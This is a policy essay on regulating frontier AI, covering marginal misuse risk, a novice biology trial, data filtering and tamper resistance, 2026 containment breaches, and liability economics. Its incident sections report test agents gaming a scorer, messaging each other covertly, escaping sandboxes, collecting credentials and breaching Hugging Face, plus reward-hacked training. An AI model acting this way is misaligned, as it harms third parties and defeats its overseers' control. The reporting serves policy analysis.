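The benefit of such a restriction depends on marginal risk. Using a framework they developed with other researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor rated the marginal risk of open models as low for finding software flaws automatically. That was reasonable in early 2024, but no model was then completing anything like the 32-step attack. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that security professionals generally think it is better for everyone to have offensive tools than for only attackers to have them. This is a good argument against withholding a model from defenders when criminals already have an equivalent, but it gives little support for publishing the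 first model of its kind, which criminals don't yet have.

That advantage doesn't last. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, put open models only six to twelve months behind closed ones. If that is still about right, a developer who withholds a dangerous model gives the rest of the world less than a year to repair its software. Some organizations will manage that, but a small hospital with old computers and no security staff may not.

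On cyberattacks, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that safety training can't make a good programming model harmless. But this supports Bengio's position more than LeCun's, because outside defenders need time that only the developer can give them. An agent with these skills can also break into a network without authorisation from anyone, so misuse isn't the whole problem.

Two results would weaken this conclusion. If criminals with the strongest models did no better against real, defended networks than criminals without them, the marginal risk would be small and ordinary law would probably be enough. The second result would be a way to remove a model's ability to attack networks while preserving its ability to program, even after a stranger retrains it. Developers could then publish the weights of excellent coding models without helping criminals attack, and a duty to limit access would be unnecessary.

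### Whether models help novices in the laboratory

The evidence on biology is different, partly because making a virus takes physical work. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in 2024 that the information was already on the internet and that the hard parts were getting materials, keeping cells alive and avoiding infection. They criticised an OpenAI study for measuring only how well people found information.

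Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question with a laboratory experiment. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, both groups used harmless materials to work on tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which supplies to use, and the supply list included irrelevant items.

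The comparison with an internet-only group makes this close to a direct measurement of marginal risk. The other group could use the best models available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in summer 2025, with the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests switched off.

The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed it, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The difference is far too small to conclude that models made people worse. Before the trial, a panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with models and 12% without, greatly overestimating both the novices' ability and how much AI would help them.

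The models did seem to help with parts of the work. Of the people who had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days earlier on average. They also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Assembling DNA went less well, because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and a novice couldn't tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which is believable for a craft people learn by watching.

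Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with a somewhat lower chance of success, no effect, or a doubling.

So few people completed the core sequence that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need around 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. Legislators considering a law about catastrophes therefore shouldn't read "no significant difference" as proof that the models added nothing.

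The age of the models is an even bigger limitation. They date from mid-2025, and both models and people's skill at using them have improved since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. They also studied only beginners. A trained biologist can notice a wrong sequence and ask for a better one, so the same model might help her much more. But the trial also made the task easier in some ways, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and didn't require participants to connect all the steps themselves.

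For now, the trial supports Narayanan and Kapoor's narrow point that knowing about biology is very different from being able to do it. A new trial with current models could reverse that. If novices with models completed the sequence several times as often as novices without them, Bengio would have much better evidence that the models themselves create a new danger.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

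The other half of the test is whether a developer could remove the harmful biological knowledge. This matters most for open models. *Tamper Resistance Is a Moving Target We Might Not Hit* explains that their safeguards have to be in the weights, because anyone can discard the surrounding software. Safety training is in the weights, but outsiders can usually undo it within a few hundred training steps.

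O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the knowledge out from the beginning. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and removed documents on dual-use biology from the training data for some of them. The procedure had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms on a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen". It passed any document that contained fewer than two of them.
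2. A small AI classifier, which the researchers had trained on examples labelled by experts, read the remaining documents and decided which to exclude.

In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, so the extra computation is not a serious objection.

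They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. The questions were harmless in themselves and served as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Anyone who always picked the longest answer would get 46% right, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. When a filtered model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, it did no better than chance. Its scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

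The most impressive result was the filtered models' resistance to tampering. The researchers tried to teach them the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant scientific text. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as the best post-training safeguards could withstand. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. It rapidly stopped working when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a company that adapted such a model for its own business could disable the protection by accident. The same training did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

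So Ng was too pessimistic when he wrote that nobody knew of a defence against people who retrain an open model. But a determined attacker could overcome the resistance. The attack took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and someone who can run 10,000 steps can easily run more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get. The stand-in collection they used had 24,453 documents, and its creators spent more than $200,000 making it and the accompanying tests.

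An attacker can also get around filtering without retraining the model. A filtered model answered well when given a passage that contained the answer, because it could still use facts it had not learned. Adding circuit breaking to the filtering prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the passage.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could simply read it, so the model may not add much. That is probably true for a short passage with one clear answer, but less obviously so for a stack of technical papers, which a novice might need the model to explain. In the laboratory trial, the people with models could also look things up online, so a filtered model might have served some of them almost as well.

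The filtered models may also have lost some useful knowledge. The researchers checked that the models had retained high-school and college biology, but left out virology and medical genomics because these overlapped too much with the material they wanted to remove. One of the questions used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge was about which viruses are good at carrying genes into cells, which a gene therapy scientist has to know. The experiment therefore shows that developers can separate weapons-related biology from history, law and basic biology, but not from the medical research that Bengio hopes AI will speed up.

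A company that keeps its weights private could avoid part of this problem. As O'Brien and colleagues suggest, it could train a model without the dangerous material and then let approved researchers connect the model to a database containing that material. The model's ability to use facts it is given would then be an advantage.

The models were also small, and the researchers stopped training them when the models could answer about half of the standard questions correctly. The models couldn't hold a conversation or operate software. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an essay on the risks of open models, calls filtering promising but notes that researchers have tested it only at relatively small scales. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from general biology and chemistry, and filtering would then have to remove far more to have the same effect.

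Filtering probably won't help with every hazard either. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help criminals. If they are right, filtering is poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks. Some hacking techniques appear in specialist documents, but most of the skill comes from understanding code, and a developer can't remove code from the training data and still sell a programming model.

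O'Keefe's position is therefore better supported for biological knowledge than for cyberattacks. A developer can remove at least some of the dangerous knowledge from a biology model before publishing its weights, and a law could reasonably require evidence that they tried. The case for making this a duty would be much stronger if researchers repeated the experiment with a leading model and virologists using it for vaccine research noticed little difference. If the virologists found the model useless, the developer would have to choose between publishing a model that can't help with virus research and keeping the weights of a useful one private.

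## Harm during training and testing: the incidents of 2026

Keeping a model's weights private protects outsiders only if the model can't harm them while its developer is training and testing it. LeCun's exemption for research and development rests on the same assumption. If development affects nobody outside the company, regulation can wait until there is a product. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

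### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can hack. Each agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no access to the internet or to one another. OpenAI also ran the models without some of the safeguards it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure everything they could do.

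The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files and gave one another assignments. About 700 then took part in the attack. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

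Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face shut them out on the 13th and announced the attack on the 16th. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own test until the 20th. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that by then Hugging Face had reported a crime to the police without knowing who was responsible. Booth adds that the immediate consequences were limited, but similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

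### What the agents were after

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to hack in the intended way, so an agent given one of them could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198.

Within hours, some agents had worked out how to produce the flags without hacking anything. But agents had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and inferred from it that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their flags. They then spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer, including by seeking clues about it on Hugging Face's servers. METR concludes that the search for these clues was the main reason for the attack, ahead of stealing answers. It used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that took part in the attack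 during its busiest hour. About 60% mainly sought information about the scorer, and about 30% mainly sought solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

OpenAI's technical report emphasizes the second motive and describes agents that looked for solutions online. METR says that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the classifications carefully. The difference matters little for the law, since in both accounts the agents attacked a third party to get a better score. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check and would have accepted the flags they already had.

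METR's evidence has other limits. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although agents running on the same model had joined the attack. METR warns that this may have made the agents look better than they were. These problems make the counts and motives less certain, but OpenAI confirms the attack and its models' part in it.

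### Other incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious code from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* attributes these breaches to a miscommunication that gave the models internet access.

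Training has affected outsiders too. OpenAI reports that on 13 May an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's exposed credentials to look for a file it needed. On 20 September, an agent in another training run contacted an outside chatbot despite limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused most other work in which its most capable models used software tools. Contacting a chatbot is far less serious than breaking into a company, but the incident happened less than a month after OpenAI published its plan for preventing such escapes.

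The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. An incident here can be an agent cheating on a task, so the number doesn't measure harm to outsiders. But the spread across companies makes it harder to blame the incidents on one company's carelessness.

### LeCun's reply

LeCun told Fortune that the rogue agents came from leaky sandboxes (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). He said that the agents did what people had asked them to do, that engineers had built the containment badly, and that better oversight would have prevented the attack.

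He is largely right about oversight. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent leaving messages for others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity took an internal service offline. Security staff repaired the service, and testing resumed on 7 July, even though the leaders who handled the outage had not understood what the agents were doing.

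OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and warns staff about dangerous behaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the software after studying the attack. The alert in June suggests that a warning helps only if the person who receives it is willing to stop the test.

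*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees told executives the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the report, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper relied on messages it saw and on unnamed employees. If the report is accurate, the tests were part of bringing a product to market, and LeCun wants governments to regulate products.

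The claim about containment is also mostly right, but it is weaker than LeCun needs. Anthropic's breaches fit it well, since somebody connected a test to the internet by mistake. OpenAI, however, says that it had tested its sandbox and that the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in other software. Olson, in *OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face*, points out that a sandbox is software and can contain bugs, while the models inside are getting better at finding bugs. A sandbox that was good enough for last year's model may therefore be too weak for this year's, even if its engineers make no new mistakes.

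ITPro suggests that OpenAI should perhaps have cut such a powerful model off from outside networks entirely. The precaution makes sense for a hacking test, which can run on copies of the software. It is harder to apply to all of training, because a developer who wants to sell agents that use the internet has to train them in an environment that resembles it.

If LeCun is right about both oversight and containment, the developer's own staff were at fault, and they made their mistakes before any product was for sale. A rule that covers only applications wouldn't have required them to monitor the test, contain it or stop it, so his explanation of the attack gives no reason to exempt the developer. He could reply that the victim can sue and that OpenAI has already suffered serious delays, but whether existing hacking and liability law is enough is a separate question.

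### Whether the agents did what people asked

Other commentators shared LeCun's first impression. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, published in July, Marcus took some comfort in the thought that the system was following instructions and just trying to cheat on a test. ITPro wrote that the OpenAI and Anthropic agents were doing what people had told them to do.

METR's report, published a month later, contradicts the most literal reading of this claim. The instructions told each agent to use only the intended flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another method. OpenAI itself describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

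In their written reasoning, the agents also described the attack as outside the task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another noted that the attack was out of bounds, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for this and found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. A few agents refused to take part. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

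A better version of LeCun's claim is that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist with difficult work and to collaborate with other agents. It had also unknowingly rewarded cheating during training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later found that this kind of cheating had increased over the training runs that produced the model.

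On this version, people caused the agents' behaviour without choosing it or knowing about it. That is a serious problem for the claim that designers can make an AI system do what they intend. It is less of a problem for LeCun's view of language models, which he already considers hard to control. However, only the developer can correct what these models learned in training.

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. This gives LeCun some support, since a developer can apparently prevent most of the behaviour with precautions it already has.

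A hundredfold reduction still leaves a risk when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If it had applied equally to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. Seven agents would probably have achieved much less, because the attack depended on hundreds of them sharing discoveries. But a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and passed them to the rest, so a few failures can matter a lot when agents can communicate. The result is also preliminary and comes from the company with the most to gain from it.

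### Bengio's reading

Marcus named Bengio among the people worried by the attack. In October he signed the scientists' call to keep the most advanced models off outside networks at first. That proposal fits LeCun's view that the problem was bad containment.

Bengio's comparison of an AI's goal to a contract with gaps also describes the mechanism fairly well. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill with a score, and the agents pursued the score. Their instructions included a rule to use only the intended flaw, but the agents treated it as something the scorer might check.

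The attack fits his account of loss of control less closely. In his scenario, a system resists being shut off because it wants to keep running. Some agents here instead volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, because the results might help other agents cheat. One group asked an agent to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and it agreed. METR's transcripts therefore offer little support for the idea that such systems develop a general drive to survive.

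The 2026 incidents offer more support for the claim that almost any goal gives a system a reason to acquire resources. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. Nobody had asked them to, and they did it to pass a test rather than to dominate anyone, which is roughly what one would expect from Russell's joke about fetching the coffee.

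Booth reports that observers called the attack the first real case of loss of control. They were half right if loss of control means that a system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and that those people can't readily stop it. The agents did act against OpenAI's intentions, but OpenAI, which didn't know in early July what was happening, was able to shut them down once it understood.

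LeCun's and Bengio's readings are therefore compatible on most of the facts. OpenAI could have prevented the attack with precautions it knew about, and the agents departed from clear instructions. An engineer would want to fix both problems. The readings differ mainly on what to expect next. If the sandbox was the main fault, incidents should become rarer as companies build better sandboxes. If the models' behaviour was the main fault, incidents should continue as models improve, unless training improves as well. The escape on 20 September is some evidence for the second prediction, but one minor incident so soon after the first can't settle the question.

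### Howard's repair

People who want no special rules for development can still cover these incidents by broadening the definition of deployment. Howard's definition already includes tests that connect a half-trained model to external systems, even inside the developer's own company. He argues that a law covering deployment in this sense needs no additional rules for training.

This is a sensible repair, and it makes the duty depend on whether the model can affect anything. A developer has nothing to report if it trains a model on text and never lets it operate software. Running thousands of hacking agents counts as deployment, even if no customer ever uses the model.

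The word "external" is a problem because OpenAI intended to connect its agents only to sandboxes and an internal service that supplied software. A lawyer for the company could argue that it had connected them to nothing external, and that deployment began only when the agents escaped. A duty that started then would be useless, so the law would have to cover any system that can act through software, including one that its developer believes is sealed off.

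With that change, most training of agents would count as deployment. Howard's claim that training needs no rules of its own would remain true, but mainly because the law would have reclassified that training.

Many proposals, including Bengio's, require a company to test a model before deploying it. If the test is itself a deployment, that requirement can't be the first safeguard. A rule on deployment would also have to cover how the developer runs the test, such as how well it isolates the agents, whether anyone monitors them and who has the authority to stop the test.

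Much of LeCun's research exemption would remain. Scientists could develop and publish methods, study the weights of existing models and train models on text without having to meet any of these duties. Howard's computation threshold would also exempt a student who runs a small agent on a university computer. The incidents don't show that releasing weights is dangerous either, since the weights of the model behind most of the attack never left OpenAI. Marcus notes that open-weight models from China helped Hugging Face respond to the attack.

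The exemption would no longer cover experiments with highly capable agents that could reach outsiders. LeCun's own comparison with drugs suggests that this limit is reasonable. In the United States, a company must apply to the regulator before it first gives a new drug to human volunteers, years before it can sell the drug. Chemists can do most of the earlier work without permission, because this work puts few people outside the laboratory at risk.

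Open models make the remaining distinction harder to make. OpenAI expects them to soon have abilities comparable to those of the agents in the attack. LeCun argues for openness partly because outsiders can test a released model and find its weaknesses, but an outsider who tests a strong hacking agent needs a good sandbox as much as OpenAI does. Duties that fell only on the organisation that trained the model would not cover people who download it to experiment.

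### Models that never reach the market

The EU's AI Act exempts more than Howard would. It does not apply to research, testing or development on a model or system before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. It also exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Other EU laws still apply to this work.

OpenAI could argue that the first exemption covered its test even after the agents had left the sandbox. The exemption does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI planned its test inside a simulated environment, and nobody intended the system to attack Hugging Face.

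Once a company has put one of its most capable general-purpose models on the EU market, the Act requires it to assess serious risks, including those that come from the model's development. This requirement could apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is much less likely to apply to the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never meant to sell it. A recital, which guides how courts read the Act, excludes models that a company uses purely internally, but only if they are inessential to its products and don't affect people's rights. Someone whose private data the agents had copied might argue that the models did affect people's rights, so it is still unclear whether the Act covers internal models.

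California's SB 53 explicitly covers developers' internal use of AI models, including models kept only for their own staff. Large developers of the most capable models must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around its developer's oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

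| Activity | Howard's proposal | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a large model on text alone | No duty | Exempt before the model reaches the market | The developer's plan must cover the security of unreleased weights |
| Testing an agent in a sandbox | A deployment if its outputs reach external systems | Exempt, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions | Probably internal use, which the plan must cover |
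| Staff using a model that the company never sells | A deployment | Uncertain | Internal use, which the plan must cover |

SB 53 describes the danger well but requires fairly little of developers. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of that threshold, although a similar attack on a hospital network might reach it. Developers also write their own plans, and the law sets no standard for a sandbox. It requires a review of the safeguards before a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model. A company could therefore have followed SB 53 and still run the July test much as OpenAI did.

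### Checks that come too late

Before these incidents, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argued in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that tests before deployment are necessary but can come too late. David Janků, who wrote the piece, points out that a dangerous model already exists by the time anyone tests it. Even if the developer decides not to sell it, someone can steal it or an employee can release it by accident. He cites the first version of Meta's LLaMA, which spread beyond the people Meta had chosen to receive it.

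Janků also doubts that the tests would find everything. Other companies can add training or tools that give a model abilities it didn't have when its developer tested it, and a capable enough model might recognise a test and behave better during it. Agents that keep learning after deployment would make the problem worse, since they would gradually change from the version that passed.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that a test can itself cause harm, a danger Janků doesn't list. One of his examples comes close. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian after engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they feared it would make the car look too cautious. Janků uses the crash to show how competition affects safety, but the car was also a prototype that Uber was testing on a public road. A law that applied only once self-driving cars went on sale would not have covered that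 test.

CFG wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build and to require guarantees of safety before development begins. Like the proof Bengio demands before training, these guarantees are difficult to provide because the model doesn't exist yet. OpenAI traced the agents' habit of sharing information without permission to rare cases in training, and the more serious forms became more common as one training run went on. An inspector would have found nothing to object to in the model before that run began, but might have halfway through.

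Some precautions should be taken before training. A developer doesn't need to know anything about the finished model to isolate its computers, turn on monitoring and decide who may stop a run. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and it could have adopted that rule in April.

Forbidding a whole type of system is a much bigger step. Janků mentions a proposal to restrict agents that plan over long periods. Such a rule might have applied to OpenAI's research model, which the company had trained for persistence and teamwork. But customers pay for the same qualities in coding agents, so a ban on training models for those qualities would have stopped this model as well as many products now on sale.

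## Who is best placed to prevent harm

Pausing a test after a serious alarm is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up persistent, cooperative agents, and either precaution might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Economists who study accident law extend this comparison to the parties involved, and call the one that could prevent a harm at the lowest cost the least-cost avoider.

### The least-cost avoider

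The principle comes from Guido Calabresi, an American law professor. As Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted the law to minimise the total cost of accidents, including the costs of taking precautions, spreading losses and running the courts. In a negligence case, a court has to decide how much care the defendant should have taken. Calabresi preferred strict liability, under which a party pays whether or not it was careless. The court then only has to find the party "in the best position to make the cost-benefit analysis" and to act on it. That party will take any precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents, because it pays for both.

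A court in Venice reasoned this way in 2003, after a girl fell against a glass wall in her school's gym. The school could have fitted unbreakable glass, as it did afterwards, and it could have bought insurance. The girl could have done little except skip gymnastics, so the court held the education authorities liable.

For AI, the least-cost avoider depends on the harm. A company that runs a coding agent can easily withhold the password to its live database. But if training has rewarded the agent for cheating, the developer is the one that can change the training. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic analyses tend to identify the developer as the least-cost avoider, and that operators can do less as models become more autonomous. These results are theoretical, but the reasoning is simple. A bank can stop many of an agent's mistakes if staff approve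 each action, but it has to rely on the developer's training if it lets the agent run overnight.

A court can also divide liability among developers and deployers. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a new Colorado law allocates fault based on how much each was to blame in some discrimination cases where an automated system influenced an important decision.

Placing liability on the least-cost avoider works badly if nobody knows in advance who that is. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, studied accidents that either of two parties could prevent, such as a collision between two barges. If one captain changes course, neither will face a lawsuit, so each has a reason to wait for the other to do it. A regulator can solve this by fining anyone who omits a required precaution, even if no accident follows. But Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa assume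 an ideal regulator and set aside capture by industry, which is what LeCun fears most.

Unlike the two captains, a developer and a bank can agree in a contract who will check what. A developer that publishes its model's weights usually has no contract with the people who download them, beyond a licence. The free-riding problem should therefore be worse for open models than for models that companies rent out.

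### Four reasons to regulate or to rely on lawsuits

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, asked in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) when the threat of a lawsuit is enough and when the government should impose safety rules beforehand. He named four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

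Differences in knowledge are mostly a reason to prefer liability to regulation, because developers know more about their models than a regulator does, and a hospital knows more about how it uses them. A regulator who can't tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them, so safe companies spend too much on precautions and dangerous ones too little. But a government institute that tests models from several companies may know about a danger that a single developer has missed. Users know their own purposes better than anyone, which is a good reason to punish them for misuse.

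When the possible harm is large, the party responsible may be unable to pay for it, which is a reason to regulate rather than rely on lawsuits. Economists call a party judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds this problem in companies that offer legal advice from AI, many of them young and short of money. Their customers often can't afford a lawyer, which also makes it hard to sue over wrong advice. A large developer can pay for much more harm, but no company could pay for the harm caused by a pandemic.

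The chance of a lawsuit varies even more. If a hiring filter rejects a woman because of her sex, she may never learn that software made the decision. A thief who uses a downloaded model will try to stay anonymous. Deployers and developers are easier to find, but their contracts may limit what customers can recover. Many providers of AI legal services include such limits in their terms of service.

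Shavell (2008), in the survey *Liability for Accidents*, estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. But courts only have to act after harm occurs, while inspectors also have to check companies that never hurt anyone. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, treats this as a basic strength of negligence law.

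How much that strength matters depends on how many people or companies a regulator would have to check. Nobody could inspect millions of users, and checking every business that builds on a model would be very expensive. But *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) counted fewer than ten developers that seemed to have trained a model with more than 1.5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That number has probably grown, but a regulator could still monitor a few dozen companies.

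Which party is best placed to prevent harm depends on the kind of harm. Liability suits a deployer whose product causes modest, visible damage. Criminal law suits a user who intends harm, if the police can find him. For a very large harm that begins with the model, duties on the developer look better, because a lawsuit would come too late and the developer couldn't pay for the damage.

### A $20 million precaution

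Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows why a company may skip a precaution that is plainly worthwhile. Let x be what it spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, and h the harm that the accident would cause. Society is best off if the company minimises

x + p(x)h.

But a company with assets y, which victims will sue with probability q, minimises

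x + p(x) · q · min(h, y).

It ignores any harm beyond what it can lose, and it discounts the rest by its chance of escaping a lawsuit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and that spending $20 million on better security would halve that chance. The $20 million would reduce the expected harm to society from $100 million to $50 million.

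A developer that could lose the whole $100 billion, and was certain to be sued, would buy the security. A developer worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion. The security would cut its expected loss from $10 million to $5 million, which is too little to justify the $20 million price. With these numbers, a developer needs at least $40 billion at stake for the security to be worth buying, or $80 billion if victims would sue only half the time.

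Suppose a user with $50,000 in savings could reduce the same risk by the same amount by spending $1,000 on a safer way to run the model. She is by far the least-cost avoider, but because she can't pay more than she has, the precaution saves her only $25 in expected damages. Liability therefore won't persuade her to take it. The threat of prison might, since it doesn't depend on her savings, but criminal law usually requires more than an ordinary failure to take a precaution.

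Shavell's remedies include safety regulation and criminal penalties. A government can also require a minimum level of assets before anyone engages in a dangerous activity. This would work against the small companies that LeCun wants to protect. Another remedy is to hold someone with control over the judgment-proof party liable for that party's harm. Making developers liable for harm their users cause would be a rule of this kind, and Ng used the example of the electric motor to argue against it. The rule makes more sense when the developer can supervise the user's account than when a stranger is running a copy of the weights.

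Courts can also raise damages to make up for victims who don't sue. If victims sue half the time, damages of twice the harm restore the incentive to prevent it. But raising damages adds no incentive for a developer that couldn't pay the original amount.

The example favours regulation partly because of the numbers chosen. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 100,000, the security would prevent only $500,000 in expected harm, and a regulator who required it would waste $19.5 million. Nobody knows these probabilities for AI, so a legislator can't calculate the right precaution. This is a good reason to begin with inexpensive duties, such as monitoring tests and protecting weights.

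A legislature can also combine regulation and liability. In Shavell's model, this is generally best unless companies have so little to lose that liability adds nothing. With both in place, the government can set a lower standard than it would need with regulation alone, because liability gives the riskier companies a reason to do more than the minimum.

### How a weak rule on applications can lower safety

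If both a developer and the company that adapts its model can improve safety, each will react to the rules on the other. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a mathematical model of this. A developer makes a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", such as a company that sells medical software, adapts it. In the simplest version they play a game in which safety is a single number:

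1. The government announces the minimum safety that each company must reach. Either minimum can be zero.
2. The companies bargain over how to share the revenue. The developer's share is δ.
3. The developer brings the model's safety up to β₀, which costs it β₀².
4. The specialist raises safety further to β₁, which costs it (β₁ − β₀)².
5. The finished product earns revenue equal to β₁, because customers pay more for a safer product.

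The developer's profit is therefore δβ₁ − β₀², and the specialist's is (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)². Either can withdraw if it expects a loss, and then both get nothing. These formulas follow the paper's worked example, which sets the basic cost and revenue factors to 1.

Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. The table's first and last rows are results from the paper, and the two rows between them follow from its formulas.

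| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the developer invests because a specialist starting from nothing would stop at a safety level of 0.25. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can invest nothing and leave all the work to the specialist. The developer's half of the revenue falls by 0.005, but its costs fall by 0.0625. The specialist still makes a tiny profit, so it complies, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without the law.

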